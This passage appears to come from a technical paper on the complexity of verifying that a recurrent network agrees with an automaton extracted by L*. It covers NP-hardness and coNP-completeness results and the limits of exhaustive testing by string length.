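A computer can always answer the question for strings up to a length limit m, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that doing so can take exponential time. Their proof measures time against the number of digits in m and uses an alphabet with one symbol. Over that alphabet there are only 151 strings of length 150 or less, counting the empty one, and a tester could try them all. The problem becomes hard only because m can be enormous even when it has few digits, so the result does not rule out answering the question quickly at the lengths used to test extracted programs.

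Alphabets with two or more symbols are a more serious problem. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and the automaton assign any string within the length limit probabilities that differ by more than a given amount, even if the network stores each value in two bits. Their proof relies on an automaton that follows many paths at once, whereas the automata that L\* extracts follow a single path for each string.

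A simpler argument covers those as well. For any logical formula, we can build a network that accepts a string of bits exactly when the string satisfies the formula, and compare that network with an automaton that rejects everything. The two disagree only on the formula's solutions, so deciding whether d is above zero tells us whether the formula has a solution, and calculating d under a uniform distribution tells us how many it has. The problem is no easier in general for feedforward networks. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same top answer is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

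These results apply to the hardest networks of each kind and to exact answers. They leave open whether a particular trained network has a short proof of agreement on 99.9% of its inputs, which is enough when the proof is combined with sampling. A tester can check every binary string up to length 30 without a proof. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁵ strings up to length 150, too many to check one by one, so a proof would have to exploit regularities in the network's weights.
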